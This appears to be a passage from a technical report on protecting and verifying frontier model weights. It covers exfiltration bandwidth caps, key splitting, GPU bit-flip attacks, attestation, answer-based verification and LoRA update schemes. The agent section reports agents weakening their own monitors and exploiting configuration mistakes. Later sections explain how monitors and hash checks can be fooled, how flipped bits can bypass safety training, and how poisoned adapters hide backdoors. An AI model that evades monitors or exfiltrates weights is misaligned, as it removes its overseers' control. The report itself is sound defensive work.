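These times assume that the thief uses the whole link, which would delay the developer's own releases. Counting outgoing bytes should expose this, and Thiergart and colleagues ask for that count as well as the cap.

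The table may still make small updates look safer than they are. A thief who quantized the weights to 4 bits before sending them would have only 0.5 TB to move, which would take 52 days instead of 208. And if the base model is public, or the thief already has an older version, the thief needs only the small update, which by design can leave in five hours.

Answers to users take up bandwidth too. Suppose the model ran inside the enclave and 100,000 people were each receiving 50 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, at four bytes a token. The link would need to carry 20 MB per second, enough for 2 TB to leave in about 28 hours. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves, or combining results inside the enclave, but a popular service would still need a fairly high-bandwidth link.

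The alternative is to carry full versions out on encrypted drives. The deployed model would need a courier nearly five times a day, and someone could steal the drive on any trip. Thiergart and colleagues admit that the rule may make training across distant sites infeasible, and mention daily exchanges of drives as a speculative workaround. A courier is a minor expense for a reference that changes once a month. The vault can also receive new references over a fast inbound link, since the cap applies only to outgoing data.

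### How many copies to keep

Recovery calls for several copies in different places, but every extra copy is another target for theft. RAND's control list includes both backups in secure locations and weight storage isolated from outside access, but doesn't discuss how the two fit together. It also gives preventing theft as a reason for backups, which is hard to follow, because a backup can replace a lost file but can't undo a theft.

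To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that each year the developer has a 1% chance of losing each copy and a thief has a 1% chance of stealing it, and that what happens to one copy does not affect the others.

| Copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that a thief gets at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

The second copy makes total loss 100 times less likely and roughly doubles the risk of theft. The third adds almost another percentage point to the risk of theft and lowers the risk of loss by only about 0.01 points. On these figures, two copies look sensible as long as no single administrator controls both. An administrator who does can erase them together, so the developer is no better able to recover than with one copy but still faces the higher risk of theft.

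If 100 groups of servers each hold the deployed weights, two more copies in a vault add little to the risk of theft. The argument for keeping few copies is much stronger for a model that never leaves an enclave. In later work on protecting research ideas, RAND points out that a company can centralize and secure its weights, whereas ideas are spread through code, documents and people's heads. A developer that scatters backups gives up some of the advantage of centralized weights.

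Encryption eases the conflict, because an encrypted copy is useless without its key. The developer can then keep several encrypted copies and concentrate on protecting the key, which may be only 32 bytes long. A bandwidth cap can't protect something that small, because even the slowest link in the earlier table could send it in less than a thousandth of a second. The key should therefore never be on the same system as the encrypted file.

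Making more copies of a single key reduces the risk of losing it but increases the risk of exposing it. Secret sharing, a standard cryptographic method, divides the key among five people so that any three can rebuild it and any two learn nothing about it. If each person has a 5% chance of losing their share, the chance that at least three shares are lost is about 0.12%. Likewise, if a thief has a 5% chance of getting each share, the chance of theft is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a single key. Splitting the key therefore reduces both risks, which extra copies of the weights cannot do. Both figures assume that the losses or thefts are independent, which depends on choosing five people who do not share an office, a manager or a password system.

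Decryption is the weak point because a server has to hold readable weights to run them. The conflict therefore remains for working copies, but it is mostly manageable for the reference, which spends nearly all its time in storage.

### AI agents inside the developer's systems

AI companies increasingly use AI agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself, to write code and run experiments on internal systems. An agent with an engineer's password can reach everything the engineer can. The limits on the vault must therefore apply to agents as well as people, and each agent needs its own account with limited permissions.

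On 16 October 2026, NIST and two other US agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The practices advise companies to give agents access only to what a task needs, and to watch especially for ways to copy model weights, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. The agencies also tell companies to expect agents to often find and exploit configuration mistakes, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports. An open permission on the reference weights is therefore a risk even if nobody has noticed it yet.

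The agencies want companies to preserve the weights after an incident to the extent an investigation needs them. In the running example, the model involved might be a few hours old and due for deletion, so the developer would have to move it into write-once storage quickly. The developer would then have to protect an additional copy of a model that has just misbehaved.

Agents give the developer another reason to keep logs elsewhere. In the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga points out that agents have already weakened their own monitors. He recommends relying on logs made by the system that receives an agent's requests, and treating the agent's own account as a claim that needs evidence.

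Thiergart and colleagues count misaligned models (models that pursue aims their developers did not intend) as a kind of insider threat, but version 0.1 contains no measures specific to them. The bandwidth cap should work against an agent as well as a person, since it does not depend on recognising who is sending the data. Two agents running on the same weights may share the same flaw, so the developer should not count their approvals as independent under two-person authorization. At least for the vault, both approvers should be people.

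## Checking which weights a running service uses

The checks so far can show that a server received version 144, but not that it is still using that version to answer users an hour later. A server usually hashes the file on its main processor and then copies the weights to its GPUs. Spoczynski and Melara point out that an attacker with access to the GPU memory, or the connection to it, can alter the weights after the hash has matched. A dishonest operator could also load a different model after the check, or send some requests to an unchecked machine.

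Ordinary mistakes can have the same effect. If the developer in the running example updates 100 groups of servers 4.8 times a day, one group will probably miss an update eventually and keep using an old version.

A developer or auditor can hash the weights in memory, have the hardware sign a statement of which weights it loaded, test the service's answers, or require a mathematical proof that each answer came from the expected weights. The right choice depends mostly on whom they are willing to trust.

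### Hashing the weights in memory

If the developer spreads the 2 TB of weights over 32 GPUs, each holds 62.5 GB. At the theoretical limit of 3,000 GB per second, a GPU could read its share in about 0.02 seconds. Spoczynski and Melara give an example of a monitor that repeats the check every 30 seconds. At that speed, the checks would take less than 0.1% of the GPU's time. Real hashing is slower because the GPU also has to do the calculations. At a hundredth of that speed, each check would take about 2 seconds, or 7% of the GPU's time, which is a lot for a busy service. Checking once an hour would use far less GPU time, but damage could go unnoticed for up to an hour.

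The developer also needs the right hash to compare with. Software that runs models often rearranges or quantizes the weights as it loads them, so the contents of memory don't match the files. One solution is to load the verified files on a trusted machine with the same setup and record the hash of the weights in its memory.

All of this assumes that the program hashes the weights that are serving users and reports the result accurately. A dishonest operator can make it report the expected hash, or keep an intact copy of version 144 in memory for hashing and answer users with another model. Hashing in memory is therefore useful to a developer checking for damaged weights on its own servers, but it gives an outside auditor little reason to be confident about which model is answering users.

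### Flipped bits in GPU memory

Computer memory stores each bit as a small electric charge, and radiation or electrical interference occasionally flips a bit. Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that neighbouring cells lose their charge.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) reported the first such attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They flipped eight bits across the four sections of memory they tested, then placed weights from five image-recognition models in the vulnerable cells. Flipping one bit reduced the models' average accuracy from 71.26% to 0.08%, based on the worst result from 50 attempts on each model. About eight attempts were usually enough to destroy nearly all the accuracy.

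The effect of flipping a bit depends greatly on its position. The models stored each weight in 16 bits, some of which hold the number's digits and others its scale. Changing the highest scale bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a small weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. When Lin and colleagues flipped a bit in the digits, average accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points.

Subtle changes to a model's weights are more dangerous than changes that make it get everything wrong, which users would quickly notice. *LM-Fix* (Tahmasivand, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks in which flipping 5 to 25 bits was enough to bypass a language model's safety training. A hash of the weights in memory would reveal even one flipped bit.

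In the *GPUHammer* attack, the attacker had to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, and the card's error correction was off. The same method flipped no bits on an A100 or an RTX 3080.

Later attacks have removed some of these limits. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, flipped about 114,000 bits per gigabyte on the A6000 with error correction off, compared with 16 in the first experiment. NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defence because it repairs any single flipped bit in a small block of memory. Even with error correction on, the new attack caused an unrepairable error about once an hour, and each one stopped the GPU until someone reset it. The researchers also used such errors to take control of the host computer, which could let an attacker falsify the hash check.

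But the attack flipped no bits on the newer GPUs tested, or on those with high-bandwidth memory, which server chips such as the A100 and H100 use. These experiments therefore don't show that the attack would work on the servers most likely to run a trillion-weight model.

### Why reloading repairs the damage

A flipped bit in GPU memory does not change the stored file, so the server can fetch a verified copy of the weights, overwrite the damaged ones, and check the hash again. It needs a copy of the version in use, because reloading version 0 would also undo a month of updates.

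At 5.2 GB per second, loading the whole model takes 6.4 minutes. The server can instead use the chunk hashes to find the damaged chunk and replace only that one, which takes about 0.2 seconds. The bit may flip again if the memory is faulty or the attacker is still using the GPU, so the developer should also move the model to other hardware.

Tahmasivand and colleagues detect damaged weights without hashing them and repair them without reloading the model. Their system runs a fixed input of about 200 tokens through the model and compares the numbers from its last layer with stored values. It detected more than 94% of single flipped bits and nearly all cases with several flipped bits, and it slowed the models by about 1% to 7.7%. After a mismatch, it finds the damaged weights and calculates their original values from extra data, which is more than 100 times faster than reloading the whole model.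 The extra data takes up 1.9% to 5% as much memory as the model, or 38 to 100 GB in the running example.

A hash would catch the single flips that this method misses, but the method can detect faults in a processor's cache or arithmetic, which leave the weights unchanged. The calculation must give exactly the same numbers every time, so each combination of hardware and software needs its own stored values.

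Neither check covers everything that affects an answer. When many conversations start with the same text, such as a system prompt, a service can save the model's intermediate results for that text and reuse them. A flipped bit in the saved results can affect later conversations even if every weight is correct. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) proposes hashing each block of saved results and checking the hash at every reuse. If the check fails, the service discards the block and recalculates it from clean weights.

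### How attestation works

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else, including the operating system. Engineers often call it an enclave, but it is much smaller than the secured network zones that Thiergart and colleagues call weight enclaves. A TEE can produce an attestation, which is evidence from the hardware, so the checker doesn't have to rely on the operator's word.

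Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a company could run a model this way. The weights stay encrypted until a server proves that it is running approved software:

1. The developer builds the program that will load and run the model, and computes its measurement, a set of hashes that identify it. Others can read the source code and rebuild the program to confirm that they get the same hashes.
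2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the start-up software, the operating system and the program.
3. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. The hardware puts the public key and the measurements into an attestation document and signs it.
4. A key service, which controls the key to the encrypted weights, verifies the signature and compares the measurements with the approved ones.
5. If they match, the key service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key. Only the program inside the TEE can decrypt it and load the weights.

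A user's software can verify the same document and encrypt its questions with the public key. Only that TEE can then read the questions, so the operator can't secretly pass them to an unchecked machine.

However, the measurement identifies the program, not the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the program to be generic, partly because anyone who inspects it could find secrets stored inside. The same program can therefore load version 144, version 60 or a completely different model without changing its measurement.

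The developer could encrypt each version with a different key and have the key service release only the key for version 144. This would assure the developer, who controls the key service, that version 144 is running, but it might not convince an auditor. For stronger evidence, the program could hash the weights after decrypting them and include the hash in a signed attestation document. An auditor who has read the program's source code would have good reason to believe that hash.

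### Where attestation can fail

Attackers may find it easier to change the rules of the key service than to break the hardware. Anyone who can edit the list of approved measurements can approve their own program and obtain the weights. If the developer keeps its keys with the cloud provider that runs the servers, the provider may be able to do this too. The developer can run its own key service instead, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that building one securely is difficult.

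Old loading programs cause a problem similar to a rollback attack. Suppose the developer replaces the loading program because it has a security flaw, but forgets to remove the old program's measurement from the approved list. An attacker can start the old program, prove that it is running, receive the key, and exploit the flaw. A TEE running in debug mode is also unsafe because its operator can watch and control what happens inside.

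The weights have to travel from the main processor to the GPU, so both need protection. NVIDIA's H100 has its own TEE features, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave out of their analysis the connections between GPUs, which a model spread over 32 GPUs uses constantly.

According to Thiergart and colleagues, Blackwell's memory isolation and code verification depend on a TEE in the main processor. If an attacker breaks into that TEE, the GPU cannot fully protect the weights by itself. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip controls access to its own memory and the main processor does not have to be trustworthy.

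Commercial chips are not built to resist physical attacks. A developer renting servers from a large cloud company may accept this, because the company has little reason to attack its own machines. It is a bigger problem for an auditor checking a developer with its own data centre, because that developer has physical access to the chips.

A service could eventually combine attestation with hashing in memory. Spoczynski and Melara want the GPU to hash the weights inside a TEE and the hardware to sign the result. Their hashing software runs on existing GPUs, but the signed result depends on TDX Connect, an Intel technology that they still list as a future capability.

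Even perfect attestation describes only the moment when the hardware signs the document, and bits in memory can flip afterwards. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode prevents the attack in *GPUHammer* because it gives each customer a whole GPU, so the attacker can't share memory with the victim.

### Testing the answers

An outsider without access to the servers can still send questions to the service and compare its answers with those from a trusted copy of the model.

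This can also reveal faults that hashing would miss because they have nothing to do with the weights. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe a bug at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks. It stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens, and some users who wrote in English received Thai or Chinese characters.

Language models normally choose each token partly at random, so two identical copies can answer the same question differently. Model Equality Testing, introduced by Gao and colleagues in 2025, therefore compares many answers. The tester collects one set of answers from the trusted model and another from the service, then uses a statistical method called a two-sample test to check whether both sets could have come from the same model.

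The test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, such as the share of positions where they have the same character. It then calculates:

difference = average similarity among the trusted answers + average similarity among the service's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

If the average similarity is 0.60 both within each set of answers and between the two sets, the difference is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.60 = 0, as expected for identical models. If the average between the sets is only 0.55, the difference is 0.60 + 0.60 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.10. The tester then has to decide whether chance could explain a gap that large, which is easier with more answers.

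The method works on any service that returns text, but many different models can produce similar sets of answers. Zhu and colleagues (2025) use more information from the trusted model. For each question, they compare one answer from the service with about 100 from their trusted copy, and check whether the service's answer has a rank consistent with chance. This requires the trusted copy's token probabilities and takes a lot of compute, because the copy must run about 100 times for each question.

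### Why identical weights can give different answers

Computers round numbers as they calculate, and the rounding depends on the order of the steps. For this reason, it often doesn't work to use the simpler check of fixing the random choices, running the trusted model once, and requiring exactly the same answer.

Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. It calculates (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds the 0.4 away each time. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101. GPUs keep more digits, but running a large model takes a huge number of additions, and their order can vary with the type of GPU, the software and the number of other requests in progress.

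A tiny difference can change which token is most likely, and the model then generates every later token from a different text. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which Qwen-3-235B, set to always choose the most likely token, gave 80 different answers to the same input over 1,000 runs.

Software can fix the order of the calculations so that the same model on the same type of GPU always gives the same result. A developer that uses this software everywhere can compare answers exactly. But large services often use several types of GPU, and outside companies that run the model may have their own software. The test then has to distinguish harmless rounding differences from a real change to the model.

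### Comparing one token at a time

Karvonen and colleagues do this by giving the service and the checker the same random seed, a number that determines all the random choices. The model gives every possible token a score. The software adds random noise to each score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = model's score + temperature × noise

The temperature setting controls how random the answers are. Because the checker can reproduce the noise from the seed, any disagreement has to come from the model's scores or from a service that did not follow the agreed method. The checker then measures how far the service's token fell short of the best one:

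divergence = highest total − total of the token the service chose

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the checker's model gives token A a score of 5.0 and token B a score of 4.8. The noise is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B, so the totals are 5.1 and 5.3, and the service should choose B. If it chooses A, the divergence is 0.2. Rounding might reverse two totals that are almost equal, but it is unlikely to reverse totals that far apart.

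The checker averages the divergence over many tokens and compares it with results from setups known to be honest, where more than 98% of tokens match exactly. Using 300 tokens of output, the method, Token-DiFR, reliably detected a model quantized to 4 bits, with an area under the curve (AUC) above 0.999. This means that if one batch of answers is picked at random from the altered model and one from the honest model, the altered batch shows more divergence at least 99.9% of the time.

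The number of false alarms depends on where the checker sets the limit, so the AUC alone doesn't give an error rate. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a developer that checks 1,000 honest batches a day would have to investigate about 10 of them.

Hardware differences make small changes harder to detect. For Llama 3.1 8B, Token-DiFR needed a few thousand tokens to detect all four changes the researchers tested, including a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, they treated outputs from both A100 and H200 GPUs as honest, and the normal variation between the two partly hid the temperature change. The test worked much better when the service and the checker both used H200s.

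These results don't show whether the test can tell version 143 from version 144. Quantizing to 4 bits is a fairly crude change, while five hours of further training may alter the answers much less. The developer would have to measure how many tokens the test needs to detect one of its own updates.

Token-DiFR requires no extra computation from the service, but the service must record the seeds. The checker needs the weights and enough GPUs to run them, but it can process a finished answer three to five times as fast as the model wrote it. Checking one answer in 1,000 would add only about 0.02% to 0.03% to the total computation.

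The auditor should choose answers at random from real traffic, because a dishonest service might recognise test questions and use the correct model only for those. If the service sends 1% of requests to another model, a random sample of 300 answers will include at least one from that model with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. Each answer has to be long enough to judge by itself. The test will still miss a backdoor if no request in the sample triggered it.

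### Fingerprints of the model's calculations

Activations, the intermediate numbers a model calculates, reveal more about which weights are running than the final text does. In TOPLOC (Ong et al., 2025), the service records the 128 largest activations in the last layer and sends them in compressed form. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the activations.

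Karvonen and colleagues argue that TOPLOC's single limit for all models is too loose to detect small changes such as quantization. Their version, Activation-DiFR, compresses the activations differently and detected 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens. It sends 25% to 75% less data than earlier methods, which typically add 5 to 20 bytes per token.

However, activation fingerprints show only that the model could have processed a text, not that it generated it. A dishonest service could generate the answer with another model, run the text through version 144 afterwards, and send correct fingerprints. Token-DiFR is harder to fool because the tokens themselves have to match those the model would generate.

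### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the service show that an answer came from particular weights without revealing them. The service first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights much as a hash does. For each answer, it then produces a proof that the calculation used those weights. Anyone with the commitment can check the proof without having a copy of the model or trusting the hardware.

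The difficulty is the computing time. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system by Chen and colleagues (2025) that takes about 2,646 seconds (44 minutes) to prove one token from LLaMA-2-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. For the 13-billion-weight version, the zkLLM system (Sun and colleagues, 2024) takes 986 seconds to make the commitment and 803 seconds to prove one pass through the model.

On these figures, the developers of TOPLOC estimate that an answer of 2,000 tokens would need 23 days for commitments and 18 days for proofs. This may be too pessimistic. A commitment to the weights should be necessary only once per version, and a proof of one pass over the finished answer could avoid proving each token separately. But even one pass is slow for a large model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of weights, the example model would need

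803 seconds × 1,000 ÷ 13 ≈ 61,800 seconds, or about 17 hours.

The developer would have released three more versions by then. A company might accept that delay for one disputed answer, but not for everyday use.

### The four checks compared

| Check | What the checker has to trust | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashing in memory | The server's operator and software | Some GPU time at every check | A second model on the server, or damage between checks |
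| Attestation | The chip maker, the loading program and physical security | Suitable chips and a secure key service | Wrong weights, unless the program also hashes them |
| Tests on answers | The checker's own copy of the model | GPUs to run that copy | Small changes, rare behaviour and answers outside the sample |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics and the published commitment | Minutes to hours of computing per proof | Answers without a proof |

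A developer looking for faults on its own servers could reasonably hash the weights occasionally and run Token-DiFR on a small sample of answers. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer needs attestation that includes the weights' hash. Testing answers would also help, because the two methods fail for different reasons.

### What changes with every update

Every method compares the service with an expected value, and a new model version can make that value out of date within five hours.

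To check weights by hashing them in memory, the developer needs a new expected hash for each version and each arrangement of the weights. If it releases 4.8 versions a day and uses three types of server that arrange the weights differently, it has to produce about 14 expected hashes a day (3 × 4.8). A missing or late hash would make a healthy server look as if someone had tampered with it.

Attestation needs fewer changes because the measurement of a generic loading program stays the same when only the weights change, so the key service can keep its approved list. The expected hash of the weights still has to change, and an update to the program needs a new measurement.

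Testing an answer requires the complete weights of the version that produced it, so the service has to record the version number along with the seed. To check any answer from the past week, the developer must keep about 34 versions, or 67 TB. Once the developer deletes a version, nobody can repeat the test on its answers.

A zero-knowledge proof needs a new commitment for every version. Scaling up the zkLLM figure in the same way gives about 21 hours per commitment for the example model, so the developer would fall further behind with each release.

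The checker must also stop accepting an old value once it is no longer valid. While servers are changing from version 143 to version 144, both are legitimate. If the checker keeps accepting version 143 after the update finishes, it will not detect a server that missed the update or an attacker who deliberately restored the old version. To prevent this, the developer can extend its signed statements about the current version into a list of every version's hash and the times when servers may use that version.

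An auditor can use the signed list to confirm that the service runs the version the developer says it released. The hash of version 0 alone is not enough to confirm this. To connect the released version to the one the evaluators tested, the auditor still needs the records of all 144 updates.

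## Updating a model without changing its base weights

In the running example, every release replaces all 2 TB of weights. The developer could instead leave version 0 on the servers permanently and put everything the model learns afterwards into a separate, much smaller file. The hash of version 0 would stay valid through every release, and removing the small file would restore exactly the model the evaluators tested.

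### How a low-rank adapter works

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Each matrix turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the original matrix, W0. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021), freezes W0 and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product acts as a correction:

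W = W0 + BA

Suppose W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million numbers. In an adapter of rank 16, A condenses the 4,096 inputs to 16 numbers, and B expands those 16 to 4,096 outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the size of such an adapter as the rank times the sum of inputs and outputs:

16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 new numbers, or 0.8% of 16.8 million.

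B starts at zero, so BA is zero and the adapted model at first behaves exactly like the base model. Training then changes only B and A.

For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues used rank-4 adapters on some of the matrices and cut checkpoint size from 350 GB to 35 MB. The base and a hundred adapted versions then need about 354 GB in total, instead of 35 TB. If an adapter for the example model were 0.8% of its size, each release would take about 16 GB, and a year of releases would need 27 TB instead of 3,500 TB.

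A low-rank adapter can make only fairly simple changes, because each correction has to pass through 16 numbers. Hu and colleagues found that LoRA matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on the four models they tried. But they adapted each model to single tasks, such as summarising conversations, so their results don't show that an adapter could absorb months of updates to a general-purpose assistant.

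### Storing the difference between two full versions

A developer that wants to keep training every weight can store the difference between two versions. The difference contains as many numbers as the model, so it saves space only if many weights stay the same, which lets the file compress well.

To make an update exactly reversible, the developer should record which bits differ between the old and new weights instead of subtracting one number from the other. If a weight changes from 0110 to 0101, the last two bits differ, so the record is 0011. Flipping those two bits again turns 0101 back into 0110, with no rounding. But if each record connects only one version with the next, a developer who loses a single record can't reconstruct any version beyond it.

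### What removing an adapter brings back

Removing the only adapter returns the model to its base. Version 0 is a better base than the pretrained model because it has already been trained to decline harmful requests. If the developer put that training in the adapter instead, a server that failed to load the adapter would answer users with a model that lacked the training. A server should therefore not start if the adapter is missing, just as it should not if a signature is missing.

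To go back from version 144 to version 143, the developer needs to have kept the adapter for version 143. It can store a complete adapter for each version, or add a new adapter on top of all the earlier ones. With the second method, it can cleanly remove only the most recent adapter. If it removed the adapter added in version 60, the 84 later adapters would still reflect training done with that adapter in place, and nobody would have tested the resulting model.

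### Keeping the adapter separate or merging it

A server can keep the adapter separate and add its correction during each calculation. This takes slightly more computation, but one copy of the base model can serve customers who use different adapters, and the base weights in memory still match their hash.

The alternative is to calculate W0 + BA once and store the result. The merged model runs as fast as an ordinary one, but the hash of its weights no longer matches that of version 0. Hu and colleagues suggest recovering W0 by subtracting BA, but rounding can make the result differ slightly from the original W0.

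Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If the original weight is 1.00 and the correction is 0.25, merging them gives 1.25, and subtracting the correction gives 1.00 again. But if the correction is 0.004, the sum is 1.004, which the computer rounds to 1.00. Subtracting 0.004 then gives 0.996 instead of the original 1.00.

Subtracting BA from the merged weights reliably restores the original bits only if the computer can store every merged weight without rounding and reproduce BA exactly. Among a trillion weights, some will almost certainly not be restored exactly. Reloading the verified copy of version 0 is safer than reconstructing it.

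### Learning in the space that rounding leaves

Many developers publish models with 4-bit weights. Merging an adapter into such a model and quantizing it again normally changes the file, so its hash no longer matches the released one. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to avoid this.

A 4-bit file stores a code from 0 to 15 for each weight and a scale for each block of weights, typically 64 of them. The code selects one of 16 levels, and the scale sets how far apart the levels are. Quantization rounds each weight to a nearby level and discards its exact position, so all the values in an interval, which Liu and colleagues call a cell, have the same code. Their method trains only the position of each weight inside its cell.

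Take a weight with an original value of 0.33, in a block with levels 0.10 apart. The released file stores the code for 0.30. Any value between 0.25 and 0.35 would get the same code. The method leaves a margin of 1% of the cell's width at each end, so the usable range is 0.251 to 0.349. The room is the distance from the released value to the nearer end of that range, here 0.049. Training then chooses a number t between −1 and 1:

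served weight = released weight + room × t

If t is 0.6, the served weight is 0.30 + 0.049 × 0.6 = 0.3294, which quantizes back to 0.30 and therefore to the released code. No value of t can move the weight out of its cell. An ordinary adapter could add 0.08, making the weight 0.38, which rounds to 0.40 and has a different code.

The method calculates each weight's t from two thin matrices, much like those in LoRA, to avoid storing every t separately. For a model with 27 billion weights, the released codes take up 12.2 GB and the update only 0.1 to 0.4 GB. Deleting the update restores the released model exactly.

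Anyone with the released file can check an updated model by quantizing its weights and comparing the codes. They have to use the original scales, because if the software recalculates a block's scale after one weight has changed, unchanged weights in the block may also get new codes.

Liu and colleagues ran this check on every weight covered by the method, up to 24 billion in one model. Rounding caused trouble here too. In one model with 8 billion weights, some cells were so narrow that storing the updated weights in 16 bits pushed 37,443 weights out of their cells. With 32-bit storage, none left. The researchers fixed this by leaving 272,192 weights unchanged, which barely reduced the available room. In two other experiments, one weight out of 1.4 billion left its cell after the sixth consecutive update.

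### How well the method teaches facts

The main test used 291 real facts, including drug approvals, rocket launches and lottery draws, and 507 questions about them. A Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights answered 1.6% of the questions before training and 95.7% afterwards. It recalled all 99 lottery draws, each with 292 million possible outcomes, so it can't have guessed them. Nine 4-bit models from the Qwen and Gemma families scored between 83% and 99% after training. The researchers had confirmed that six of the nine did not know the facts beforehand. It is unknown whether the method can teach skills as well as facts.

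Keeping an ordinary adapter separate also leaves the released file unchanged, so Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches. They also measured perplexity on unrelated text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower values are better.

| Update to Qwen3-1.7B | Questions answered | Perplexity | Released codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 28.7 | Unchanged |
| LoRA, kept separate | 95.5% | 44.1 | Unchanged until someone merges it |
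| LoRA, merged | 90.9% | 35.5 | Changed |
| In-cell learning | 93.3% | 43.6 | Recoverable even after merging |

In-cell learning taught about as many facts as the separate adapter and did about as much damage elsewhere. The merged adapter did the least damage. The benefit of in-cell learning is therefore limited to letting an operator merge the update and still recover the released codes. The current software also loses much of the advantage of a 4-bit model. It either expands the merged weights to 16 or 32 bits, which takes far more memory, or recalculates the update as the model runs, which doubles the response time.

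### What happens after several updates

A model that learns new facts tends to forget earlier ones. Liu and colleagues taught the small Qwen3 model six batches of 500 invented facts, one batch after another. By the end, it retained 19.3% of what it had learned from the first batch. With a technique called rehearsal, in which half the training material for each later batch came from earlier batches, it retained 84.8%.

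The model had initially learned only 54.8% of the first batch, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. By the end, the model had retained 31% of all 3,000 facts with rehearsal and 12.6% without it. A model trained on all the facts at once learned 61.2%.

The cells also fill up. Each update starts from where the last one left the weight, which is usually closer to an edge. In a test with four updates, each left about 82.5% of the previous room, and the model learned about 255 facts from the first. If the number of new facts stays proportional to the room, the total over any number of updates is

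255 ÷ (1 − 0.825) ≈ 1,460 facts.

About 90% of that learning would happen in the first 12 updates, which the developer in the running example makes in two and a half days. Smaller updates would use up the room for learning more slowly.

This estimate is rough because in one model file the number of facts learned stayed proportional to the available room, but in another it did not. In a six-update version of the test where the room never shrank, the model still learned only about half as much from the last batch as from the first. Liu and colleagues attribute much of this decline to weights that have reached the limit of their allowed movement, so further training has little effect on them.

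To restore the room, the developer can quantize the updated model with new scales, which the researchers call consolidation. This creates a new release with a different hash. Across five consolidations in three experiments, between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes changed each time, and average accuracy on four standard tests fell by 0.80 points. The main six-update experiments consolidated after every second update. On the example developer's schedule, that would mean a new base every ten hours, which defeats the purpose of keeping it fixed. The developer could still store version 0 in the vault, but it would no longer be the base of the running service.

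Teaching the facts did more damage than consolidation. Over six updates to a model with 8 billion weights, the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, fell by 13.7 points. It had already fallen by 8.2 points after the first update, before any consolidation. Scores on the other three tests fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points. When the researchers removed the limits on how far weights could move, the HellaSwag score still fell by 14.5 points, so the limits probably didn't cause the loss.

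All these results come from one group's technical report, and independent researchers do not seem to have replicated them. The group ran 190 of the 206 kinds of experiment in its archive only once. The report lists eight claims that the group withdrew from earlier drafts, including one that consolidation has no measurable downside. This openness makes the work easier to judge, but a developer would need to repeat the key tests on its own model before relying on the method.

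### An intact base does not mean a tested model

Whichever method the developer uses, users get answers from the base plus the update, while the evaluators' results for version 0 apply only to the base. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own method, and one of their failed experiments shows how much the updated model's behavior can differ from the base's. They trained a LoRA adapter on a model with 4 billion weights at too high a learning rate, then forced every changed weight back into its cell. Quantization returned exactly the released codes, but the updated model's perplexity on unrelated text had risen from 24 to about 2 million, and it could not answer any questions about the new facts.

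Each adapter needs its own release tests. An auditor can't identify the running model from the base model's hash alone, so the signed manifest should also include the adapter and the settings that control how the server combines it with the base. LoRA, for instance, multiplies the adapter's correction to the base weights by a scaling factor. Doubling that factor doubles the correction without changing either file's hash.

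The checks on running servers have to cover the adapter too. An attacker who replaces a 16 GB adapter can change the model's behaviour without modifying the 2 TB base, and a monitor that hashes only the base will not detect the change. Old adapters still have valid signatures, so an attacker can use them in rollback attacks, just as with full checkpoints.

### Adapters that weaken safeguards or hide backdoors

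The risk is greatest when the adapter comes from someone else. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that public sites such as Hugging Face host hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters, which users often merge and deploy after only a quick check. Its experiments showed that poisoned training data can reliably put a backdoor in an adapter. A model combined with such an adapter will have the backdoor even if the base is clean, with a correct hash and a good safety record.

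Normal use may not reveal that an adapter is malicious. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a malicious adapter can still do its advertised job well, and that its weights are hard to inspect for hidden behaviour. Such adapters can also spread quickly, since users share them and combine them with others.

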